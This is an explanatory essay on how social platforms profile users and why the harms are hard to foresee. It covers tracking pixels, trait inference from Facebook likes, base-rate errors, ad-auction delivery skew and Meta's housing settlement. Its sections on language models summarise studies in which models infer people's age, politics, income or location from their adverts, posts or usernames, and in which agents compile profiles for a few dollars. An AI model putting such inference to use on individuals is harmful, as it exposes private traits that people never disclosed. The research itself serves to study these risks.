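# Unanticipated harms from algorithmic profiling on social platforms, and why users cannot predict them

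## What is algorithmic profiling, and what do social platforms collect?

Algorithmic profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube profile their users to choose which adverts and posts each of them sees. Most users pay nothing, and the money comes largely from advertisers who want to reach particular kinds of people, so a fuller profile is worth more to the platform. Users benefit too, because people upload far more than anyone could look through, and software that guesses what a person wants to see saves a lot of searching.

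Kohl notes in *The Pixelated Person* that attempts to predict what people will buy, or whether they will repay a loan, are not new, but the supply of behavioural data has changed. This data records what people do, including their clicks, pauses, likes, searches and locations. Kohl also explains that the word "personalised" is slightly misleading, because the software sorts people into groups. It searches many people's records for attributes that tend to occur together. When a new person resembles a group, the software treats that person as likely to share the group's other attributes, though the pattern need not hold for every member. In Kohl's example, young men may tend to drive recklessly, but an insurer cannot conclude from this that a particular young man does. Kohl adds that those who use such predictions often treat "highly likely" as certain.

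The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the European Union, distinguishes three kinds of data in its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020):

- Provided data are what a person deliberately supplies, such as the age on a profile page.
- Observed data come from using a service or a device. The posts someone has liked are an example, and so are the GPS coordinates of their phone.
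- Inferred data are facts or scores that a platform or advertiser derives about a person who never supplied them, for instance that someone is probably interested in cycling, judging by the websites they visit.

People know what they typed into a form, and many have a rough idea that platforms record their clicks. Inferred data are the hardest for users to check because users don't supply them. They also most need checking, since inferences can be wrong.

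### One evening on a platform

Marta and her evening are invented, but the steps follow what regulators have described and what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes about its own systems.

At seven o'clock she buys a tent from an online shop. The shop's pages contain a tracking pixel, a few lines of code that report visitors' actions to a platform. When a page loads, the code makes Marta's browser send a message to the platform's server, separately from anything it sends to the shop. The message typically carries the page's address, the action (looking, adding to the basket, paying) and an identifier from a cookie or from the device. The identifier lets the platform match the visit to an account. Marta sees none of this, and she does not need to have Facebook open.

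In its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Facebook's social plug-in, which is similar to the pixel. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, the court held the website's operator jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards, because the operator had no part in deciding that. So the only company Marta knowingly dealt with has no say over most of what happens to her data next.

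At nine Marta opens Facebook, watches a video about bad knees to the end and likes a friend's photograph of a mountain path. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from December 16 of that year, lists the categories of information the company records: the types of content people view and how they interact with it, the time, frequency and duration of their activities, their purchases, the hashtags they use, their location, their network, and signals from their device, including whether the mouse is moving, which helps to tell humans from bots.

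The platform then adds inferences. The simplest, according to European regulators, is that a person who likes a post or watches a video enjoyed it. The platform might combine this with the data about the tent, and with the behaviour of other people who bought tents and liked mountain paths, to give Marta a high score for outdoor holidays. Neither she nor an outsider can easily find out whether it also gives her a score for joint trouble.

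Marta's feed comes from a recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes one such system, which gathers a pool of public posts, predicts which of them the user is most likely to find interesting or engage with, and uses those predictions to choose and order what appears. The predictions draw on whom and what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with. Whatever Marta does next becomes new observed data for the next round of predictions. This kind of ranking measurably affects behaviour. In *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026), Meta credits improvements made in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7% rise in views of unpaid feed and video posts on Facebook. The figure measures viewing and doesn't show whether people were glad to see the extra posts.

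Adverts reach Marta differently, because both the advertiser and the platform choose who sees them. The advertiser names the audience it wants, such as women between 30 and 45 who live near mountains. The platform then picks the people in that audience it predicts will be interested, a step called ad delivery. When Marta sees an advert for walking boots, she has no way to tell which of the two choices put it there.

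Before bed she asks Meta AI, the company's chat assistant, whether she can manage a long trail with a sore knee.

### What platforms collect now

Until recently, that last question would not have affected her adverts. Meta (2025) began notifying users on October 7, 2025 that it would use their typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to help choose the posts and adverts they see. The change took effect in most regions on December 16, 2025. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month at the time. In Meta's own example, which is close to Marta's case, someone who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or adverts for boots.

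Meta promises not to show people adverts based on conversations about their health, religious or political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also keeps WhatsApp conversations out of the profile unless the user has linked that account to their other Meta accounts. But the promise on sensitive topics applies only to adverts. Meta's privacy policy says that it personalises features and content, though not adverts, using specially protected information that people choose to provide. Marta's question was about both her knee and a trail, and Meta's announcement does not explain how the software classifies such a conversation.

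Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook will also record what other people tell the assistant about a user. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in July, lists much the same categories, with new detail on AI agents.

A second change, in the summer of 2026, affected how Meta uses data about Marta's tent. Shops had long reported purchases to Meta, which used the reports for adverts. Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that the reports would now also shape people's feeds and its AI's answers, so somebody who has bought a tent might see more camping videos. It stressed that it was collecting nothing new. It also withdrew the setting that let people disconnect these reports from their accounts, but kept the one that controls whether it uses them for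 personalisation. Gangwar (2026) observed in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that switching personalisation off does not stop the collection.

TikTok has also expanded its data collection. *TikTok expands data collection in Europe, the United Kingdom and Switzerland* (Duong, 2025) reports that from November 30, 2025, the company would collect precise location in those places, where its policy had previously allowed only approximate location. It would also collect people's activity on websites they open inside the app. *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026) reports that the January 2026 US policy added data from AI interactions. The wording captured in July 2026 in ConductAtlas' *AI interaction data collection* covers prompts, questions, files and responses. In a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, TikTok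 also states that it infers users' age, gender and interests, and that it does no profiling with "legal or similarly significant effects".

These policies can be inconsistent even within one company. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* in September that Meta was making privacy a centrepiece of Muse, its newer assistant. Nine days later, Hutchinson (2026) relayed in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* a *Wired* report that security researchers had found the Muse app extracting information about users' personal contacts.

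Data brokers are companies that collect, infer and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. Some have supplied data to platforms. In an earlier version of its *Data Policy*, Facebook disclosed that it received information about people's online and offline purchases from outside data providers, and in the United States it once added brokers' figures on household income, a practice it later ended. Brokers also collect data from trackers, shops and offline records, so a broker as well as Facebook could end up with a record of the same tent purchase. Meta says it does not sell anyone's information. If so, brokers must get theirs in other ways. Staying off the platforms is only a partial defence, since Meta collects some information about people who have no account.

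### The harms that people have reported

Nothing bad happened to Marta, but Saurwein and Spencer-Smith (2021), in *Automated Trouble*, collected cases that linked algorithms to harm on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram or Twitter. They searched in English and German for media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019, worked out how each harm came about, and sorted all the cases into five groups with similar causes. The last column below is an addition to their scheme, because many of these harms have little to do with profiles.

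| Kind of harm | A reported case | Does it depend on profiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Moderation software removes a picture of a nude statue | No; the software examines the picture |
| Manipulation by users | Members of a German far-right group post the same hashtags at once to push them into Twitter's trends | Hardly; the target is a measure of popularity |
| Reinforcement of existing problems | Beauty adverts go to women and fashion adverts to the young | Yes |
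| Enabling harmful practices | Facebook's tools let advertisers hide housing adverts from ethnic minorities | Yes |
| Platform power | A Facebook app offers a private connection and records which rival apps people use | It needs behavioural data, but competitors bear the harm |

Saurwein and Spencer-Smith's collection shows the range of harms but not how often they occur. It includes only harms that a journalist or an academic noticed, and they remark that algorithmic harm is often barely noticeable to the people it affects. The less noticeable harms, which are the ones at issue here, are therefore probably under-represented. The evidence is also stronger for some groups of harms than for others. On "filter bubbles", feeds that show people only what they already believe, they cite studies that found a limited effect, and they want more research before anyone concludes that platforms time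 notifications to keep users checking the app. It seems right to me to carry forward a modest form of their firmest conclusion, that harm rarely comes from software alone and usually comes from its combination with commercial interests, platform design and what people do with both.

### Unanticipated by whom?

A harm is only ever unanticipated by somebody. The candidates are the user, the outside researcher and the company, and they can fail separately.

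In March 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had gained access to personal information on 87 million Facebook users. Few of those users can have expected this. Yet according to *Social Media Privacy*, by the American privacy group EPIC, the group had described the weakness to the Senate in 2008. An app that one person installed could by default read much of the information about that person's friends. Facebook had built this mechanism and almost certainly knew about it too. By contrast, in a 2014 case that Saurwein and Spencer-Smith class as an error, Facebook automatically showed a man a cheerful album of his year that featured his child, who had recently died. The company's designers had failed to anticipate a problem that any friend of the man would have foreseen.

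Publishing a policy does not mean that users anticipated its consequences. When TikTok made Americans accept new terms in January 2026, many were alarmed by a reference to "immigration status" that they had not read in the earlier version. According to Fortune (2026), the phrase had been in the policy since at least August 2024, and experts traced it to the language of Californian privacy law.

An unanticipated harm is a harm from profiling that a specified party did not foresee when the data was created. A warning from the company helps if only users failed to foresee the harm, but the company cannot warn them of a harm it did not foresee either. Foreseeing a kind of harm is also not enough to foresee a particular case. Anyone can predict that some adverts will hurt people who see them, but usually not when the harm will occur, whom it will affect or how large it will be.

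Users can't easily predict when profiling will harm them because platforms can change how they use information after collecting it. In 2012 WhatsApp's founder promised users that it would never sell their personal information. Facebook bought the service in 2014, and in 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' information with Facebook for targeted advertising. Someone who weighed the risks sensibly in 2012 would not have accounted for this. Meta decides case by case how long it needs to keep information, so users have no obvious date after which they can rule out new uses.

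Who is harmed depends partly on the group patterns that Kohl describes. A model that is right about most people who behave like Marta will be wrong about some of them, and she cannot know whether it has assigned her a trait she lacks, which is called a false positive. Who is harmed also depends on what other people do, as when users' details leaked to Facebook apps that only their friends had installed.

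Size is the hardest of the three to judge, even after the harm has happened. Some content does little damage in small quantities but a lot once a platform spreads it widely, so the harm to any one viewer may be too slight to notice. When the harm is a worse deal, measuring it requires knowing what would have happened to the same person without the profile. Kohl gives the example of a lender who infers from someone's searches that they are desperate for a loan and charges them a higher interest rate. The harm is the gap between that rate and the one the lender would otherwise have offered, but the borrower sees only the higher rate.

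## How can ordinary behaviour reveal what a user never disclosed?

A platform can estimate something Marta never told it because other users have shared that information about themselves. The method, which is older than today's AI, starts with a table in which each row is a user and each column is an action, such as liking a particular page. A cell holds a 1 if the user did it and a 0 otherwise. In the invented table below, three people have told the platform whether they own a dog, and Marta has not.

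| User | Hiking page | Camping stoves | Muddy boots video | Opera page | Owns a dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Marta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

A real table can have tens of thousands of columns, and almost every cell is 0, so software compresses it by merging columns in which the same people tend to have a 1 into one score. Here hiking, stoves and muddy boots go together, and a single score for outdoor life would keep most of the information in the three columns. Nobody chooses these scores, and in a real system many of them don't correspond to anything that has a name.

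Next comes training. The software takes the people whose answer it has and looks for the weights that best turn their scores into that answer. For a quantity such as age, the result is a sum:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₙCₙ

The Cs are a person's scores, and α and the βs are numbers learned in training. For a yes-or-no trait, the software calculates the same kind of sum, s, and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose α is −2 for dog ownership and the outdoor score has a weight of 1.5. Someone with an outdoor score of 0 then has a 12% chance of owning a dog, and Marta, with a score of 2, has a 73% chance.

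The last step is to apply the same weights to everyone who never answered the question, which takes almost no computation. Marta cannot prevent this by keeping quiet about her dog, because the weights come from Ana, Ben and Chloe. She would also have to keep quiet about hiking, and she has no reason to think that hiking matters.

### Facebook likes in 2013

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) applied this method to Facebook likes, which were public by default at the time. The 58,466 American volunteers had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell owned, and had shared their profiles, likes and psychological test results. The table had 55,814 columns, one for each liked item, which the researchers compressed into 100 scores, or 30 for a few traits with less data. They took the known traits from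 profiles, tests and surveys, except for ethnicity, which they judged from the profile pictures of 7,000 people. They trained the model on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test.

| What the model had to tell apart | Result |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
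| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65% to 73% |
| Whether a user's parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 60% |

These percentages measure how well the model ranks people, not the share of people it labels correctly. The 88% means that if you picked one gay man and one straight man at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two measures can differ widely when a trait is rare.

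For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Age reached 0.75, intelligence 0.39 and satisfaction with life only 0.17. Openness, a personality trait, reached 0.43, which is close to the 0.50 correlation between people's own scores when they take the same openness questionnaire twice.

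Few of the likes that revealed users' traits had an obvious connection to them. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular but weakly informative likes, such as Britney Spears. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries, a link no user could have foreseen when deciding whether to like the page. Even a single like gave the model some information, and each additional like added less.

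The participants were young volunteers, with an average age of 25.6. The researchers counted a man as gay if his Facebook profile said that he was interested only in men, so the model learned from men who were open about it. Men who hide their orientation have the most to lose from a correct guess, and they may well like different pages. The researchers could not test whether the 88% figure holds for these men, because they had no record of their actual orientation. The same limit applies to any system that learns from what users disclose.

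### Why a good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Take an invented platform with 100,000 users, of whom 2% have some trait. A model catches 80% of the people who have the trait and wrongly flags 5% of the people who lack it, which sounds like a good model. It finds 1,600 of the 2,000 users with the trait. But 98,000 users lack the trait, and 5% of 98,000 is 4,900. The model therefore flags 6,500 people, and three in four of them are false positives. As a formula:

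share of flagged people who have the trait = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%

This problem arises because the trait is rare. If half of the users had it, the same model would flag 40,000 people correctly and 2,500 wrongly, so 94% of its labels would be right. This is one reason guesses at someone's sex are less worrying than guesses at an unusual illness or belief. The model's overall accuracy also hides the problem. It classifies 94.7% of all users correctly, mostly because it correctly leaves 93,100 of them unflagged, but software that flagged nobody would be correct for 98%.

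The same arithmetic applies to the 2013 figures. Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's scores for gay and for straight men follow two bell curves of equal width. A cut-off low enough to find 80% of the gay men would then also catch about 21% of the straight men. Among 1,000 men, that makes 34 correct labels and nearly 200 wrong ones, even though the model ranks a pair of one gay and one straight man correctly 88% of the time. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer wrong labels but miss more gay men.

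An advertiser can profit considerably from such a model. Suppose that on the invented platform it costs 10 cents to show somebody an advert, and that people with the trait bring in an average of $1 each while everybody else brings in nothing. Showing the advert to all 100,000 users costs $10,000 and earns $2,000. Showing it only to the 6,500 flagged users costs $650 and earns $1,600. Using the profile turns a loss of $8,000 into a profit of $950, even though about three quarters of the flagged users don't have the trait. The advertiser only needs a group in which the trait is more common than usual, and here it is about twelve times more common, so nobody has a commercial reason to find out which 4,900 people the model got wrong.

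Most targeted adverts are harmless, since someone who sees boots they don't want loses very little. Profiling is more serious when it labels people in a way that can hurt them. Kosinski and colleagues cite an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. They point out that vouchers for maternity clothes could have tragic results if they suggested, rightly or wrongly, to an unmarried woman's family that she was pregnant, in a culture that does not accept pregnancy outside marriage.

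Commercial profiles contain many errors, as far as outsiders have been able to check. When Pew Research Center (2019) asked American Facebook users about the interest categories the company had assigned to them, 59% said the categories reflected their real interests and 27% said they were not very or not at all accurate. In a test reported by North Carolina State University, 146 users went through their lists and rejected 29.3% of the interests. The 27% and 29.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew counted users and the other test counted interests.

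Profiles from data brokers may be worse. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) checked over 90 ready-made audiences from 19 brokers in three field tests, reported in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, and found that quality varied greatly. Neumann later told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that such audiences are often inaccurate, "sometimes barely better than finding the right customers by random chance", and that those on sale in 2024 were no better than those of eight years earlier. The invented advertiser would lose money on an audience that poor, so the profitability of profiling varies a good deal between sellers.

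### What language models changed

The 2013 method needs data on many people whose traits are known, and a separately trained model for each trait. These requirements mostly limited its use to platforms, data companies and researchers. A large language model learns during training many associations between what people write and who they are, so someone can give it a stranger's comments and ask about the stranger's age or job without first collecting examples.

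The best-known early test, by Staab and colleagues (2024), used 520 real Reddit profiles hand-labelled with eight traits. It showed that language models could infer such traits without having memorised the text, according to *SPARC* (2026), a later paper on profiling from speech. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Privacy* that the strongest model did about as well as human analysts, although only the humans could look up further context.

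### Reading a person from their adverts

The adverts people see carry information about them, even though they don't choose those adverts as they choose what to write in a comment. This is because the platform's ad delivery has already picked people it expects to respond. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the adverts that people had been shown. In 2022 Meta removed options that let advertisers target by political belief, religion, sexual orientation or interest in health causes. But delivery can still follow such traits when no advertiser has asked for them, and the adverts then reveal some of what the platform has worked out.

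The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded the adverts they saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also answered a detailed questionnaire, which gave the researchers true answers to check their inferences against. After excluding people with too little data, they had 891 users, 435,314 advert views and 63,864 browsing sessions, or about seven adverts per session. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, without any special training, to describe each advert briefly, infer details about the user from each session, and combine the results from all of a user's sessions into one profile.

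The researchers compared the profiles with a simple baseline that always gave the most common answer in the Australian population, according to the census and an election study. The middle column of figures below is an additional check, calculated from the paper's breakdown of its sample. It shows the score for always choosing the most common answer among the volunteers.

| Trait (number of possible answers) | Commonest answer in Australia | Commonest answer among the volunteers | Language model |
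|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36% | 64% | 75% |
| Age bracket (7) | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Education (3) | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Employment (3) | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Party preference (5) | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Income bracket (12) | 9% | 16% | 9% |

The census baseline was easy to beat because the volunteers were unlike the Australian population. Of the 891 users, 62% were men, about three quarters had a degree, and only 3% supported the Liberal–National Coalition, which the baseline predicted for everyone. Compared with always guessing the volunteers' most common answer, the model did much better on age and clearly better on gender, but only three to five points better on education, employment and party, and worse on income. Giving the model extra background on Australia changed no score by two points or more.

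The adverts do contain some information about politics and education. The model identified some Greens voters, which a fixed answer of "Labor" could never do. Chen and colleagues also report a score that gives every group equal weight, however small. On that score the model reached 24% for party preference, while always answering "Labor" would get about 11%. The model's guesses at age were off by less than one bracket on average, which may be close enough for an advertiser or a fraudster who wants people of about 70. Income was harder to predict, with guesses off by 2.7 brackets out of 12. Likes and written posts appear to be more informative about income. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, used them to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income. That accounts for less than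 a fifth of the variation in income.

The comparison with people rests on 100 sessions judged by six human annotators and several models. The cheap model took 138 seconds and cost about 18 cents, while the humans needed around two hours, or $40 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The paper therefore reports that the model was 52 times faster and 223 times cheaper. Given only one session at a time, the cheap model beat the annotators on employment (51% to 38%), education (47% to 34%) and party preference (32% to 25%), though always answering "Labor" would have beaten both on party preference. The annotators beat it on gender by 74% to 60%, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the cost figures do not cover, matched them. The comparison is not exact, since the humans looked at pictures of the adverts and the models read descriptions.

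These findings cover only volunteers who used Facebook on a computer in one country. The data come from both before and after Meta removed the sensitive targeting options, so they cannot show how much the removal achieved. But newer models outperform Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the same adverts may reveal more today. I worry less about the percentages than about how little control Marta has. She can decide not to post, but she cannot do much about which adverts appear, and any browser extension with permission to read the page can see them.

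### Reading a person from their posts

Posts give better results than adverts. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system that guesses someone's traits by linking the people, places and habits in their posts into a network, and records which posts each guess depends on. They tested it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On SynthPAI, a collection of invented Reddit-style users, it got 86.7% of 700 traits right across 269 users. On PANDORA, which contains real Reddit histories, it got 84.6% right for 208 users, but only for age and sex.

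Khan and colleagues count a guess as right if it is compatible with the truth, such as an age range that contains the true age, or the right country in place of the right city. In their test, their system was less accurate than simply giving the model all of a user's comments at once, which scored 88.7% on the invented users and 92.1% on the real ones, though it failed on seven people whose histories were too long. Their more elaborate system adds a record of the evidence behind each guess. For real users, a typical guess depended on about 3% of their posts.

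Deleting those few posts often doesn't prevent a correct guess. The researchers started with guesses that had been right and removed every post the system had cited. For real users, 73% of the guesses were still right, compared with 88% after removing the same number of posts at random. Clues to a person's age appear in many places, so when one is removed the system often finds another.

Clues that are harmless on their own can also expose a user when combined. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, give the example of a map in a delivery screenshot, a nearby restaurant and a station that keeps appearing on someone's way home, which together narrow down where the person lives. They built a test with 50 invented users, 500 posts and 1,569 images, in which 63% of the exposed facts emerged only from combining posts. They chose that proportion when they designed the users,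 and they say the test does not estimate how common such exposure is on real platforms.

Models that can browse the web can guess users' traits without anyone first collecting their posts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave two OpenAI models only the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had reported their own traits in a 2018 survey. The models guessed gender, age, social class and political leaning, and were right more than half the time on every trait, except for one model's guesses about politics. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds for some traits. For age, "adult" covered everyone from 25 to 64, and half of the original survey's participants were older than 33, so answering "adult" every time would probably have done well.

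The same researchers set up 48 dummy accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still guessed the traits of the suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a picture, and were about as accurate as before on gender and politics. The sample is too small to prove much, but the models seem to have relied on names and faces. People who post very little may therefore still be profiled, largely from stereotypes.

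### What the test data leave out

Du and colleagues attribute the weakness of these tests to an ethical problem. A good test would need a large collection of real people's activity together with their actual sensitive traits, and publishing it would cause the harm that the researchers want to measure. That is why the 520 Reddit profiles from 2024 never became public. Researchers have instead used invented users and volunteers, which distort the results in different ways.

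In tests on invented users, a language model writes posts to fit a profile, and a language model then tries to recover that profile. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people judge these risks, notes that SynthPAI, a dataset of invented users, pairs its texts with traits that language models can reliably infer, so high scores on it partly reflect how it was made. *SPARC* reports that SynthPAI's creators checked their conclusions against real data, which gives some reassurance about the ranking of models but less about the percentages. Real histories are longer and messier. The score of AutoProfiler, a more automated rival that Khan and colleagues included in their test, fell from 88.3% on the invented users to 57.0% on the real ones, largely because it could not complete the task for 64 of the 208 people.

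People who volunteer for studies or post openly tend to be unusually easy to profile. PANDORA's labels come from Reddit users who displayed their age or sex beside their names, and Khan and colleagues kept only those whose labels stayed stable. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent, a model that searches the web by itself, compile profiles of 30 computer scientists who had consented. Over 90% of the facts were correct, and each profile cost under $3. The researchers chose scientists because their careers are well documented, and they call the result a worst case. An ordinary user with a common name and a locked account would be much harder to profile.

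Other gaps make the tests understate what is possible. None of these studies used records that only a platform can see, such as how long someone paused on a video or what they bought in another company's shop. A platform can also train on far more than 58,466 people. The published accuracies therefore describe what an outsider can infer from limited data, and none of them can be taken as the accuracy of Facebook's profile of Marta.

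## How do targeted adverts reach the people they can hurt?

An advert can reach people it hurts because the advertiser chose them as its audience, or because the platform selected them from within that audience. An advertiser that targets such people usually does so knowingly, but the platform's delivery system can single them out without anyone intending it.

In 2019 Facebook let advertisers target users by over a thousand ready-made attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones, according to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). Advertisers could also upload a list of phone numbers to target, reach people their tracking pixel had recorded, or ask Facebook to find users who resembled their customers.

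Some harms came directly from Facebook's targeting tools. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, showed they could buy housing adverts that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Whittlestone, Vold and Alexandrova mention in *The potential harms of online targeting* that the tools also let advertisers target teenagers who were feeling stressed or anxious. They distinguish weaknesses that all humans share from those caused by a person's circumstances, such as poverty or mental illness. An advertiser who targets either kind of weakness intends to use it.

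In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. The change did not affect how Facebook itself chose which people in an advertiser's audience saw an advert.

### How the platform chooses

Whenever a space for an advert opens in somebody's feed, Facebook holds an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

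total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking or filling in a form. The quality score is its estimate of how good the advert is overall. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Meta's software, which does not report individual bids to them.

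An imaginary lender offers the platform $20 for each loan application and asks it to show the advert to all adults. Omar is in debt and Lena is not. The only competing advert is for garden chairs, and the quality scores are zero to keep the sums simple.

| | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's bid per application | $20 | $20 |
| Predicted chance of applying | 1% | 0.2% |
| Value of the loan advert | $0.20 | $0.04 |
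| Value of the garden chair advert | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Advert that appears | Loan | Garden chairs |

Omar sees the loan advert although nobody targeted debt, and the platform may not even hold a score for debt. It can show him the advert because people who browse and click as he does have often applied for loans. The loan advert wins whenever the predicted rate is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $20 is 10 cents, which is what the chair advert is worth.

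The formula doesn't account for whether the loan would be good for Omar. He might apply because he has found a cheaper way to repay what he owes, or because he is desperate and would accept any terms. Either reason raises the predicted chance that he applies, and the lender pays $20 for the application in both cases.

The bid also affects who sees the advert. If the lender bid $60 per application, showing the loan advert to Lena would be worth $0.12, and she would see it too. A lender with little to spend therefore mostly reaches people the platform expects to respond and people few other advertisers want.

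### Adverts for everyone that do not reach everyone

Ali and colleagues were the first to show on a real platform that advert delivery alone could skew an advert's audience. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts that linked to real websites, changing one thing at a time.

In one experiment, the same advert was aimed at the same audience with budgets from $1 to $50 a day. On the smallest budgets, over 55% of the people who saw it were men, and on the largest, under 45%. Lambrecht and Tucker, whose adverts for science careers had gone mostly to men, had earlier suggested that women may cost more to reach because more advertisers want to reach them. A small budget would then lose the auctions for women, which fits this result.

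Ali and colleagues next changed the adverts' content. A bodybuilding advert went to an audience that was over 75% male and a cosmetics advert to one that was over 90% female, and the picture accounted for nearly all of the difference. To test whether viewers' reactions or Facebook's software caused this, they made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all American users, the invisible "masculine" pictures still reached audiences with a higher share of men than the invisible "feminine" ones, roughly 58% compared with 44%. This strongly suggests that Facebook's software classified the pictures and predicted who would like them before anyone had responded.

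For job adverts, the researchers also needed the race of the people reached, which Facebook does not report. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer people's race from Facebook's report of where they saw an advert. They advertised eleven occupations at the same time, with the same budget and targeting the same audience. The people who saw adverts for lumber jobs were 72% white and 90% male, while those who saw adverts for supermarket cashier jobs were 85% female and those who saw adverts for taxi jobs were 75% Black. In a similar test with housing adverts, the Black share ranged from 51% to over 72%, depending on the property.

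The job figures are the most extreme results, and they describe the researchers' own adverts rather than job adverts in general. But competition from other advertisers cannot explain them, because it affected all the adverts equally. An employer that wanted applicants of every kind would have had the same problem and might never have noticed, because Facebook did not show it the racial breakdown of its audience.

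Delivery can also steer people towards a bad offer. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, tested this with colleges. American for-profit colleges have a higher share of Black students than public ones (25% against 14%), a history of aiming their marketing at minorities, and graduates who earn less and default on loans more often than comparable students elsewhere. The researchers paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one that also offered online degrees and admitted most or about half of its applicants. They ran both adverts of a pair at once, to audiences that were half Black and half white, and compared the Black share of the people reached:

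D = Black share for the for-profit college − Black share for the public college

If delivery ignored race and everything correlated with it, D would be about zero, even if one group was online more that day. With neutral adverts that showed no people, D was above zero in all six tests and statistically significant in five. When the researchers used the kind of picture each college puts in its own adverts, D increased, from 7 to 11 percentage points for one pair.

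The researchers also advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for the advert for one of these, DeVry University, was 52% Black, against 44% for Colorado State University. The gap was significant for two of the three universities. An 8-point gap is much smaller than the gaps between the job adverts, and the study did not track whether anyone enrolled. Even a college that had stopped aiming at Black students would have reached more of them than its public rival did, because the platform had learned from the years when similar colleges did aim at them.

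### The 2022 settlement and what it changed

According to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the department filed a complaint on June 21, 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms for housing adverts relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement six days later. The department described the case as its first challenging algorithmic bias under that law.

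Meta agreed to stop using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing adverts. The tool found people similar to those an advertiser already knew. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta also had to build a system by December 2022 to reduce the skew in who was shown the adverts. Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts as well. The National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, said court oversight would end on June 27, 2026.

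Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advert runs, the system compares the people who see it with the people who could have seen it. For gender, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, weighted by how many adverts they usually see, and men account for 40% of an advert's views and women for 60%, the variance is 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the audience. Variance by race is calculated the same way, except that Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids. Among adverts with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required a variance of no more than 10% in 91.7% of adverts for gender and 81% for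 race.

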